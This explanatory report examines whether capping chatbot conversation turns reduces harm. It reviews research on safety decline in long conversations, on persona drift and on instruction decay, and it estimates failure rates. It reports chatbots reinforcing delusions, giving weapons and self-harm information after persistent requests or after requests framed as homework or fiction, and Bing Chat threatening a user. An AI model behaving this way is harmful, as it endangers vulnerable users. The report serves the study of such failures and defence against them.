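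Claude Haiku 4.5 first recognised the problem on day 3, Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on day 6, and all three mostly kept to that view. The two GPT-5.1 models first recognised it on days 7 and 14 but became consistent only on days 21 and 24. Six models, including GPT-4o, took until day 21 or later. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5 never recognised it. Even after recognising the problem, neither GPT-5.1 model ever advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

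The study confirms that models differ greatly in how they respond over a long conversation, even when each writes its own replies. It shows less about the effect of length, because the user's messages became more alarming every day. A model that recognised the crisis on day 22 may have needed the earlier 21 messages to do so, or the day 22 message may have been enough by itself. Sending that message to the model in a new conversation would have distinguished these explanations, but the study didn't do this. The increasingly alarming messages may also explain why GPT-4o improved late in this script but deteriorated in Lee's.

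### A simulated user who keeps asking

Replays and fixed scripts are limited because the user's next message never depends on what the model has just written. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. They tested three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) on two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for dangerous information about weapons. A separate classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

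Depth counts messages, starting from zero for the original request, so depth 1 is the chatbot's first reply, depth 11 its sixth and depth 101 its fifty-first. The table gives the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply (depth 11) | Fifty-first reply (depth 101) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
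| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

To get the figures for the sixth reply, the researchers followed every branch of a tree of possible conversations, with two alternatives at each message, and repeated this ten times. This is impractical for longer conversations because the number of branches doubles with each message, so for the fifty-first reply they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request.

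In every row, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total decline had happened by the sixth reply. Salmani and Lewis say the decline begins at about depth 3 or 4, around the second reply. A five-turn cap would end these conversations just before the sixth reply, after much of the decline had happened.

Ordinary conversations can also go wrong this early. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable AI behaviour, includes real ChatGPT conversations of two to five turns in which such behaviour appeared only after the first reply. It selected them for this pattern, so they show that it occurs within five turns but not how often.

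The persistent-user experiment confounds length with persistence. Suppose a model has the same small chance of giving in each time the user asks, and tends to keep complying once it has given in. The share of safe replies would then fall as the conversation went on, even if length itself had no effect. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a comparison in which the user chatted harmlessly for 100 messages and then made the request once.

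Salmani and Lewis checked whether the simulated user had become more aggressive. As the conversation went on, the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe, while the model's replies continued to get worse. This is some evidence that the replies depended on the conversation history as well as the latest message. But Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful goal, and they do not claim that length alone caused the decline. They also note that the classifier's judgements may have shifted as it read more hostile conversations. The experiment used only two requests and three fairly small models. It shows that a model that responds safely at the first turn can become unsafe under pressure, but not how often this happens with users who apply no pressure.

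### How long a test has to be

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found that two ChatGPT models could look alike in a short test and very different in a longer one. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user interested in conspiracies, signs and grand theories. Half the conversations used ChatGPT's normal chat interface, with research assistants copying the messages across by hand, and half used the API, which developers use to call a model directly. Two research assistants graded every reply.

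In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 were scored on how much they reinforced delusions and escalated the emotional tone. Their scores were close in the first few turns, so a test of three or four turns would have found little difference between them, but they diverged sharply in the second half of the conversation. Over all 20 turns, ChatGPT-4o's average score was more than three times ChatGPT-5's for reinforcing delusions and about six times as high for escalation.

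An average over the whole conversation can also mislead. The two models referred the user to outside help about equally often, but ChatGPT-4o's referrals peaked at turn 4 and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased as the conversation went on. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT-4o calmed the user and recommended professional help for the first five turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about turn 7. The user needed help more as the delusion grew, so ChatGPT-4o's referrals were less useful overall.

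Kimi K2 adapted its messages to each reply, which made the conversations more realistic but meant that the two models were soon answering different messages. A slightly more encouraging reply at turn 5 could lead to a wilder message at turn 6, which could then lead to an even more encouraging reply. Some of the later gap between the models probably came from this feedback. The gap is a fair measure of what a user would experience, but it exaggerates how differently the models would answer the same message.

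The sample was small, with 14 opening messages per model and interface, and the graders agreed only moderately. The researchers never compared the simulated user with real users. They used ChatGPT's temporary chats to keep the conversations separate, so they could not measure the effect of memory from earlier sessions.

### Separating length from what was said

None of these experiments isolates length, because a longer history also contains more troubling material. One way to isolate it is to lengthen the context without adding conversation. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) did this with agents, padding their context with text that was random, irrelevant to the task, relevant to it or drawn from several tasks. Many agents became less capable as the padding grew, and some declined quickly once it passed 100,000 tokens. Their rates of refusing harmful tasks changed unexpectedly, and the kind of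 padding and its position also made a difference.

So length can affect safety by itself, at least in agents, but the amounts of text involved are far larger than in most conversations. Lee's script averaged about 260 tokens a turn, and at that rate a chat would need nearly 400 turns to reach 100,000 tokens. Bing Chat's testers were far short of that after 15 questions. Web pages the chatbot retrieved would have added to the total, but length alone is unlikely to explain what happened to the testers.

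The opposite method keeps the conversation the same length and removes what the model said. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral text and compares its final answer with the one it gives after the original history. Replacing a reply with a brief acknowledgement removes its content but also shortens the context, so either change could explain a different answer. The researchers therefore added a version that repeats the neutral text until it has as many words as the reply it replaces. They picked 300 conversations for this comparison before seeing any of the length-matched results, so they could not choose cases that suited a conclusion.

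Their experiment used ordinary tasks, but the method would suit a chatbot like Bing Chat. A tester could keep every message Roose wrote, replace the chatbot's declarations of love with neutral text of the same length, and then send the question about the rake. If the replies stayed sensible for the next few turns, the chatbot's own words had been sustaining the behaviour. If they drifted back to love, Roose's messages were enough to cause it. *The Assistant Axis* examines what happens inside a model during this kind of drift.

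### Testing a particular chatbot

The experiments establish that the conversation so far can change a model's replies substantially, in a direction that depends on the model. They do not establish that a certain number of turns is dangerous, or that longer conversations are worse in general. A company therefore has to test its own chatbot, and it can use the conversations that prompted the complaint. It would resend the user's message before each bad reply several times with the full history, with no history, and with neutral text as long as the history. Its decision about a cap would depend on the results.

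| Replies to the same message | Likely effect of a cap | Model with a similar pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Bad with or without the history | Little benefit | Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Bad only with the full history | Fewer bad replies, as long as users do not rebuild the history | GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro |
| Bad with the history or with neutral text | Fewer bad replies, whatever the topic | Some agents with very long contexts |
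| Safer with the full history | Loss of evidence that helps the model | GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 |

A chatbot may fit more than one row. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 became worse at discouraging harm as the history grew but showed no clear change in sycophancy, so the company would have to decide which behaviour the cap is meant to address. The company should also test some conversations that went well. If it tests only conversations that ended badly, the original replies will look worse than the new ones because of how it chose the conversations, as happened with the GPT-4o replays.

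The number of replies needed depends on how common the behaviour is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30.0% to 41.1%, a tester needs about 290 independent replies in each condition. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300. Replies from the same conversation are not independent, so a test that uses several from each conversation needs more. A company can generate thousands of replies in a day, but it may have only a few real conversations to start from, and repeating a test on one conversation shows only how the model behaves in that conversation.

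The test should run in the product itself where possible. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, although OpenAI presented the two as closely equivalent. For ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat interface showed more negative behaviour than the API.

Results also go out of date. In October 2025, the same researchers tested ChatGPT-5's API and found roughly ten times as much positive behaviour as negative, whereas results from that August had shown the reverse. OpenAI may have changed the model in between. Later that October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described a recent update to ChatGPT's default model that had cut undesirable responses by 65–80%. A cap based on the August results would have targeted behaviour that had largely disappeared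 two months later, which only a new test could have revealed.

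## Explaining why behaviour shifts as a conversation goes on

If a chatbot needs a turn cap, its weights must make bad replies likely in some of the contexts that long conversations produce. Replaying those conversations can confirm this without showing what in them causes the bad replies. A cap will help a lot if the cause is the amount of text, but much less if a single message is enough.

Researchers have proposed four main explanations, and several may apply to the same chatbot.

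| Explanation | What changes during the conversation | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The model loses track of what the user wants | Answers get worse but keep their usual manner; restating the task helps |
| Instruction decay | The original instructions lose influence as the context grows | Even a long, harmless conversation weakens obedience; repeating the instructions restores it |
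| Imitation | The model continues patterns in its own and the user's earlier messages | Replacing those messages helps, even if the conversation stays as long |
| Loosely fixed character | Some subjects draw the model out of its assistant character | The shift can come at any turn; a practical request can reverse it |

### Losing track of the task

Microsoft first explained Bing Chat's behaviour by saying that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues studied a similar confusion in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving arithmetic problems, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and only later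 mentions how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt.

Across 15 models, scores were 39% lower on average when the user split an instruction over several messages than when the user gave it all at once. Splitting the instruction lost little information, since models that received all the pieces in a single message scored 95% as well as with the original wording. In the longer conversations, the models tended to guess at missing details, answer too early and then rely on that answer even after the user supplied more information.

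Most of the decline came from inconsistency. When the researchers ran each conversation ten times, the better runs were only 16% worse than with a complete instruction, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The researchers scored answers and not tone, so the results don't show whether the chatbots' character changed.

Splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause this confusion in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so a five-turn cap would come too late. Restating everything in a final message raised GPT-4o's average score on four tasks from 59 to 77, still below the 93 it scored when given the full instruction at the start. A reset could therefore help a confused model, as long as the user then put the whole request into one message.

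Length alone does not always make a model lose track. In *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o still had all 12 tracked facts right after 140 turns of noisy conversation, and a DeepSeek model still had them right after 200. Those facts stayed in the conversation or were repeated, so the task was easier than piecing together a request from scattered details.

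### Instructions that lose influence

A company's instructions to its chatbot usually come at the start of the context, before the conversation. These instructions can lose influence as the conversation gets longer, which is called instruction decay.

The proposed mechanism involves attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Each earlier token gets a share of the attention, and the shares add up to 1. If every token got an equal share, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t tokens of conversation would get this fraction of the total:

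P / (P + t)

A 500-token prompt would get half of the attention after 500 tokens of conversation and a tenth after 4,500.

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which two copies of Llama 2 70B, each with its own system prompt, talked to each other for eight rounds. For example, one copy might be told to reply in French and the other to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question, and a program scored whether the reply followed the instruction. Within the eight rounds, the copies became significantly less likely to follow their instructions. The copy under test also began to follow its partner's instruction, although it had seen only the partner's messages. This result is the closest experimental match to Microsoft's remark that Bing sometimes copied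 the tone of users' questions.

In a smaller Llama 2 model, the system prompt's share of attention stayed roughly level during each reply and dropped sharply between turns. Li and colleagues proposed that this decline caused the disobedience, but acknowledged that they had shown only that the two occurred together.

Newer models still have the problem. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models an instruction about style or format at the start of a 50-turn conversation. By the last turn, compliance had fallen by 26% on average. When the user replaced the instruction partway through, the models followed the new one about as well as they had followed the original at turn 1, though compliance then often fell faster than before. A generally confused model should have had trouble with the new instruction too, so this result favours instruction decay over confusion.

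Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how quickly a prompt's influence fades. Xiang gave small models two different prompts followed by identical human-written text, so any difference in a model's internal state had to come from the prompt. Beyond the first layers of trained models, the difference shrank roughly as t^(−α), where t is the length of the shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At that rate, ten times as much text leaves 20% to 28% of the difference. Increasing a model's attention to an instruction made it follow the instruction better, which supports attention as a cause of the fading, but also made it echo the instruction in its replies.

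In a real conversation, an instruction can last by shaping the chatbot's early replies, which stay in the context as examples. Xiang's method deliberately excludes this effect. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken conversation, models followed instructions as well or better in longer tasks. The researchers had supplied earlier replies that all obeyed the instruction, and they suggest that the models imitated these replies. In *SEQUOR*, a model's own lapses presumably stayed in the history, which may be one reason obedience fell.

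Instruction decay can even make a chatbot safer. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven models told to play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models gradually played their characters less faithfully, especially when the user asked for help with ordinary tasks, and replied more as they would without a character. They also refused more unsafe requests. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, answered a question about how to hurt someone at the start of the conversation but refused to answer it after 102 rounds.

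These conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows, so the software had not dropped the original instructions. Instead, the instructions' influence had weakened, and the models had moved back towards the character they got from post-training, which happened to be safer than the assigned one. A company that relies on its system prompt to make a poorly trained model behave should expect the model to become less safe as a conversation goes on.

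### Imitating earlier messages

Because a language model continues text, a pattern that appears in a conversation is likely to persist. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, asked models a series of related questions and recorded whether each reply contained a false statement, was sycophantic or refused to answer. They then compared two probabilities:

P(behaviour | the previous reply showed it) − P(behaviour | the previous reply did not)

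The difference would be zero if there were no carry-over. It averaged 31 percentage points in three open-weight models. It was nearly 60 points for refusals but only 12 or 13 for false statements.

Much of this persistence may come from the questions, since a model that refuses one dangerous question is likely to refuse a similar one next, whatever it said before. Shuffling the questions so that the topic kept changing greatly weakened the persistence. In a further test on one Llama model, the researchers kept the question the same and varied only whether the previous reply had shown the behaviour. The difference was between 3 and 20 points, depending on the data. That test used only questions that the model had answered both ways, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that imitation has a real but smaller effect of its own.

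*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates imitation from length more directly. It measures models' accuracy at turn 100 of a task while varying how many of the earlier answers were wrong. Models made more errors when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and larger models were no less affected. Length could not explain the difference, since every conversation was the same length. The effect disappeared when models reasoned before answering, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes.

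Models may need only a few examples to imitate. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an online comment was appropriate, after histories in which about 90% of the earlier answers were the same. These histories shifted the probability of a given answer by about five percentage points on average, and by roughly twice as much on items about which the model was already unsure. Five earlier turns had the same effect as 50, so a cap of 10 or 30 turns would not have reduced the shift. Temkit did not test histories as short as the four turns that precede the last reply under a five-turn cap.

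A model can also follow earlier mistakes in a conversation and get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's accuracy on spatial puzzles in a clean conversation barely predicted its accuracy when the conversation already contained two wrong answers. The link was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their confidence gave them some protection against earlier mistakes.

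### A character that training fixed only loosely

The other explanation concerns the assistant character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for that character in the activations of three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text, and unlike the weights, they change with every token.

The researchers began with a list of 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked the model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. Another model checked which replies played the role. The researchers averaged the first model's activations over those replies to get a list of numbers called a role vector. They also averaged its activations over its replies to the same questions when it was not playing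 a role.

The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two kinds of average:

v = (mean activations of ordinary replies) − (mean of the role vectors)

This difference is a direction, v, in the space of possible activations. To place a new reply on this axis, the researchers average the reply's activations to get h, then calculate the projection ⟨h, v⟩, which measures how far h extends along v. A high value means the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant, and a low value means it resembles the state in which the model plays other characters.

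The researchers then changed the activations directly to check whether the axis affects behaviour. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Pushing models towards the assistant end significantly reduced harmful replies to prompts that used role-play to get around safety training.

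The researchers had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 play users in four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. Each set contained 100 conversations per setting, each up to 15 turns long. The models under test had no system prompt, so losing track of one could not explain any drift. They stayed within the assistant's usual range while helping with code and writing. In therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI's nature, all three tested models drifted far towards the other end, whichever model played the user.

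The same number of turns had very different effects depending on what the user wrote. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in character. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its experience and requests for a particular literary voice tended to draw them out of it.

Leaving the assistant character does not always cause harm. The axis measures how far a model has moved from that character, but gives much less information about the character that has replaced it. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful replies.

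### The latest message or the whole history

The most important result for caps concerns how the models moved along the axis. Let a_t be a model's position at turn t and u_t the user's message at that turn. If each message pushed the model a little further from where it already was, then

a_t = a_(t−1) + g(u_t)

and the message would predict the change in position. If the model responded afresh to each message, then

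a_t = f(u_t)

and the message would predict the position itself.

The researchers tested both predictions on 15,000 user messages, using a numerical summary of each message's meaning. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation (R²) in the model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The 10% figure is unsurprising if the model responds afresh to each message, because the change then also depends on the previous message, which the calculation left out.

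On this evidence, behaviour may shift in long conversations largely because of what users eventually say, rather than because of length itself. Few people open a conversation by confiding a trauma or demanding to know what a chatbot feels, but some do so after ten turns. If so, a cap would work by ending conversations before users send such messages. It would not help someone who sent one at the start, and it would cut off long coding sessions for no benefit.

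However, the result does not rule out an effect of earlier turns. A message about shaking hands and loneliness probably comes from a conversation that has been emotional for some time, so its wording carries information about those turns. The researchers note that each user message depends on what came before. Their calculation cannot separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of the conversation that led to it.

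Another experiment in the same paper found that a single earlier turn affected how a model behaved. The researchers opened conversations with 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, then followed each with the same set of 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Because the requests were identical, the difference came from the opening turn. Nicholls and colleagues also got different replies to the same messages from Lee depending on how much of his conversation came before them, and in the studies of imitation, changing only a model's earlier answers changed its later ones.

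Earlier turns can also lose their influence on a model's behaviour. In one conversation, Qwen gave unethical answers after a prompt told it to play a broker of insider-trading information. The user then asked several practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the model's position returned to the assistant's range. When next asked about obtaining a fake passport, it refused half the time. The ordinary questions had partly undone the role without a reset, which would have removed it at once.

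Swapping histories between conversations could settle how much the latest message and the conversation history each matter. Researchers would take late messages that make sense on their own from therapy-like and coding conversations. They would send each message after its own history, after an equally long history from the other kind of conversation, and in an empty session. If only the latest message mattered, the replies would be much the same in all three cases. If history mattered, an emotional conversation would shift the model's position even when the next message was about code.

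Two further versions would separate the causes of any effect. Repeating the system prompt just before the last message should help if instruction decay is the cause, and replacing the model's earlier replies with neutral text should help if imitation is. The researchers would need to score harmful replies as well as positions on the axis, because companies impose caps to prevent harm.

### Where long conversations settle

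These explanations don't establish whether a model keeps changing for as long as a conversation lasts. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, found that it may settle down. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, sometimes against a copy of themselves and sometimes against a different model. When copies of one model debated, their replies started out similar to those of other models, then moved towards an end state typical of that model. They call these end states attractors, a term for states that a changing system tends to reach from different starting points.

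The headline measure is weak evidence that the models reach distinct end states. It divides the average squared distance to another model's final replies by the spread of the model's own, and treats any value above one as separation. The formula cannot give a value below one, even for two models with identical replies. Better evidence is that repeated runs of the same model ended in similar places, and that the pattern held when the models had no sides to argue. The models also had recognisable habits. Claude Haiku commented on the conversation itself far more than the others, and Grok argued most.

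Partners shifted some models' end states more than others'. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way from its own usual end state towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku moved only about a quarter of the way. A user might therefore change one chatbot's manner much more easily than another's.

The best-known attractor is harmless in itself. Anthropic reported that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. No one knows exactly why, but one suggestion is that each copy responded with slightly more enthusiasm than the other had shown.

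If a chatbot settles into a bad state, a cap has to end the conversation before that happens. Lowering the cap from 60 turns to 40 may achieve nothing, because the chatbot may already have settled by turn 40. But conversations with people may settle later than conversations between two models, in different states or not at all, because people get bored, change the subject or leave.

### Which explanation fits Bing Chat

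No single explanation accounts for all of Bing Chat's incidents. The explanation that its character was loosely fixed best fits its distress over lost memory and the start of the trouble in Kevin Roose's conversation. In both cases the user had brought up the chatbot's own nature, one of the topics that drew models out of character in *The Assistant Axis*.

Imitation better explains why the behaviour continued, including the three questions that the chatbot kept repeating to Roose. When he asked for help with a rake, the chatbot stopped talking about love, as we would expect if the latest message matters most. It soon returned to the subject, which suggests that the earlier conversation still influenced its replies. Imitation could also explain why the chatbot kept insisting on the wrong year in the *Avatar* argument, but not why it was rude.

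Confusion is a poor explanation for Roose's conversation, because the chatbot responded to what he had asked, often in alarming detail. Instruction decay is harder to judge. It cannot explain the threat to Marvin von Hagen, in which the chatbot put its rules above his safety, because that threat came too early. Microsoft's instructions could have weakened by the later turns of Roose's conversation. But the models in *Persistent Personas?* became safer as their instructions faded, because their default character was safe. Decay could have produced Sydney's behaviour only if Bing's model had no safe default character, and Microsoft has not published what the model was like without its instructions.

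Evidence from other models can make an explanation of Bing's behaviour plausible but cannot prove it. Nobody has published measurements of the 2023 model's activations. The models in these studies had different training, and most of the users were simulated. *The Assistant Axis* covers only three models, none of which is a frontier model or was trained to reason before answering. Imitation and sensitivity to the latest message appear in so many models that Bing's probably had both, but how strong they are varies too much between models to estimate their strength in Bing's.

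Microsoft could have tested whether the earlier turns mattered by opening new sessions with Roose's two messages about the shadow self and comparing the replies with those he received at turns 15 and 16. Equally dark replies would have meant that the first 14 turns were unnecessary, and that a turn cap could not stop anyone from getting the same result by asking sooner.

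## Estimating what a turn cap prevents and what it lets through

How many bad replies a turn cap prevents depends on how often the chatbot fails at each turn and on what users do when they reach the cap. Some will stop, and others will continue in a new session. A company can measure failure rates by replaying conversations, but until it has imposed a cap it can only guess how users will respond. It can still estimate how many bad replies the cap would prevent under each likely response and see how much the estimates differ.

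### Adding up the failures

Let f(t) be the failure rate at turn t, meaning the probability that the chatbot's reply at that turn shows the behaviour the company wants to prevent. The expected number of failures in a conversation of T turns is the sum of the rates:

E = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(T)

The sum is correct even if one failure makes the next more likely, as long as each f(t) is the average rate at that turn.

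Suppose a chatbot fails in 2% of its replies at turns 1–5, 6% at turns 6–20 and 15% at turns 21–50 (these rates are invented). A 50-turn conversation then has 5 × 0.02 + 15 × 0.06 + 30 × 0.15 = 5.5 expected failures, of which 4.5 come after turn 20.

Now suppose the company caps sessions at five turns. A user who stops at the cap can expect 0.1 failures but loses 45 replies, about 40 of which would have been fine. A user who starts new sessions until they have used 50 turns has ten sessions with 0.1 expected failures each, or 1.0 in total.

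That figure assumes every session starts without context from earlier ones. If cross-session memory brings back enough of the first session to keep all the later ones at the 6% rate, the total is 0.1 + 45 × 0.06 = 2.8. A user could also paste in a description of how the chatbot used to talk. If this put every later session in the 15% range, the total would be 0.1 + 45 × 0.15 = 6.85. That is more than with no cap, because the user would skip turns 6 to 20, where the rate is lower.

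| What happens (illustrative rates) | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, 50 turns | 5.5 | Over 99% |
| Cap of 5, user stops | 0.1 | 10% |
| Cap of 5, user restarts with an empty history | 1.0 | 64% |
| Cap of 5, memory keeps later sessions at 6% | 2.8 | 94% |
| Cap of 5, user restores the chatbot's worst state | 6.85 | Over 99% |

The last column treats failures as independent. Real failures tend to cluster, because models imitate their own earlier replies, so the true chances are probably lower.

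For the user who restarts with an empty history, the cap removes 82% of the expected failures but still leaves a 64% chance of at least one. The expected number is the better guide for flattery, which does its damage by repetition. If the failure is giving a usable method of self-harm, one reply may be enough, so the company should look at the chance of at least one failure, shown in the last column.

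### When a cap does nothing, or makes things worse

For a user who restarts with an empty history, a cap of k turns replaces the whole series of rates with the first k, repeated. Over T turns, where T is a multiple of k, the expected number of failures is

E = T × (average of f over turns 1 to k)

The cap therefore helps this user only if the chatbot fails less often in its first k turns than over the whole conversation. If it fails in 5% of replies at every turn, the user can expect 2.5 failures in 50 turns, whether in one session or ten, and the cap prevents failures only if it makes people talk less.

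If the failure rate falls as a conversation goes on, restarting increases the expected number of failures. In the scripted conversation with Lee, GPT-5.2 Instant became safer once the conversation contained more evidence of his condition. If a chatbot fails in 6% of replies at turns 1–5 and 2% after that, an uncapped conversation of 50 turns has 1.2 expected failures, compared with 3.0 across ten sessions of five turns.

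The estimate will also be wrong if the failure rates come from users unlike those the cap is meant to protect. A company that takes f(1) to f(5) from all its users mostly measures people with short, practical requests. Users who restart ten times may get worse replies than average even in the first five turns. If each of those turns had a 10% failure rate for them, restarting would give them 5.0 expected failures, compared with 5.9 in one long conversation. The cap would reduce their failures by only about 15%, although the average rates implied a reduction of four-fifths.

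### From one user to the whole product

A product has many more short sessions than long ones. To estimate failures across all of them, let S(t) be the share of sessions that reach turn t. The expected number of failures per session is then

E = Σ S(t) × f(t)

If 90 of 100 sessions last 5 turns, 9 last 20 and 1 lasts 50, the same illustrative rates give 9 failures in the short sessions, 9 in the medium ones and 5.5 in the long one, for a total of 23.5. This distribution loosely resembles the pattern Microsoft reported for Bing Chat. A five-turn cap reduces the total to 10 if everyone stops there, or to 13.6 if everyone who wanted more turns restarts with an empty history, so it prevents between 42% and 57% of the failures.

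Most of the remaining failures occur in sessions that never reach the cap. The chatbot fails in only 2% of replies in those sessions, but there are 90 such sessions. In a popular product, a small error in the measured failure rate at turn 1 can therefore change the estimate more than a large error at turn 50.

### Failures that come before the cap

Researchers have measured failure rates at a few conversation lengths, which is enough to roughly estimate a turn cap's effect. A six-turn cap would have allowed 67% to 75% of the total decline in safety that Salmani and Lewis measured with a persistent simulated user.

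GPT-OSS-20B's unsafe replies to the medical request rose from 10% at the first reply to 54% at the sixth and 72% at the fifty-first. If the rate rose in a straight line between those points, a 51-turn conversation would contain about 30 unsafe replies. A six-turn cap would cut that to about 2 for a user who stopped at the cap, but only to about 16, or roughly half, for a user who kept starting new conversations until they had used 51 turns in total.

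Someone looking for dangerous information may need only one unsafe reply. The sixth reply was unsafe in 54% of the six-turn conversations, so at least that share contained one. Salmani and Lewis also cite earlier research on automated attacks that stop as soon as they succeed. One method succeeded on most of its tasks in fewer than five turns. A cap of five would therefore be a weak defence against a skilled attacker, though it might stop an amateur who needed more turns.

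*DelusionEval* gives an estimate for people in distress. Removing 350 earlier messages lowered GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 41.1% to 30.0%, eliminating 27% of the failures. The remaining 73% occurred with at most 20 messages of history, about ten turns.

The 27% figure is rough because the two rates come from different sets of excerpts. The true figure could be higher, since a five-turn cap would also remove some of the remaining history. With a real cap, some users might never have reached the point of writing those messages, while others would have brought the same distress to a new session.

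The choice of model made a much larger difference than the length of the conversation. With the same short histories, Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviours in 11.2% of GPT-5.4 Mini's replies and 64.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. For GPT-5.4, another 100 messages of history added an estimated 4 percentage points. If a company's chatbot behaves like Gemini 2.5 Pro did in this test, even a strict cap would leave most of the problem in place.

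### A test made of first answers

The lowest possible cap is one turn, which allows a question and an answer but no follow-up. An October 2026 test of ChatGPT shows roughly what such a cap would let through. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group formerly called the Center for Countering Digital Hate, published the results in *Safety Not Found*. Brinsa describes the procedure in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*.

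From 13 to 16 October, the researchers used four free accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one each in the US, the UK, Ireland and Canada. They asked the same 30 questions from each account, each in a new conversation. The questions were split equally among eating disorders, substance abuse, and suicide and self-harm. The researchers judged 49 of the 120 first answers (41%) harmful, including half of those about eating disorders.

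The researchers then returned to the 71 questions that had received safe answers and spent up to 20 more minutes on each, often presenting the request as homework, research or fiction. Of these, 49 now produced a harmful answer, bringing the total to 98 of 120 (82%). The total might have been higher, but OpenAI paused the Irish teen account partway through this stage, and the researchers counted the unfinished attempts as safe.

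Half of the 98 harmful results therefore came from the first reply in a new conversation, which no turn cap can prevent. A ban on follow-up messages could have prevented at most the other half, and only if users didn't open a new chat and present the question as homework in their first message.

The percentages depend on a broad definition of harm. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), the researchers counted an answer as harmful if it gave instructions, encouragement or other enabling information, or presented the behaviour as positive or normal. An answer with such information counted as harmful even if it also included a warning or a crisis line. This standard is reasonable for a 13-year-old, who can ignore the warning and use the rest, but it groups answers of very different severity together.

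The group chose its questions to be dangerous, so the 41% doesn't measure how often teenagers receive harmful answers in ordinary use. It also used only 30 different questions, and asking them from four accounts gives less information than asking 120 separate questions would. If memory was on, earlier questions from the same account could have made ChatGPT more or less careful in later answers, even in a new conversation.

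OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and objected that researchers do not apply this method consistently across AI products, Brinsa reports. The objection matters for ranking ChatGPT against its competitors, but it does not dispute that ChatGPT gave these answers. The group's own standard does not depend on comparisons between products. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) quotes the group as calling the stakes "too high for safeguards to fail even once". That standard makes the chance of at least one failure the relevant measure, and a turn cap reduces that chance least for users who persist.

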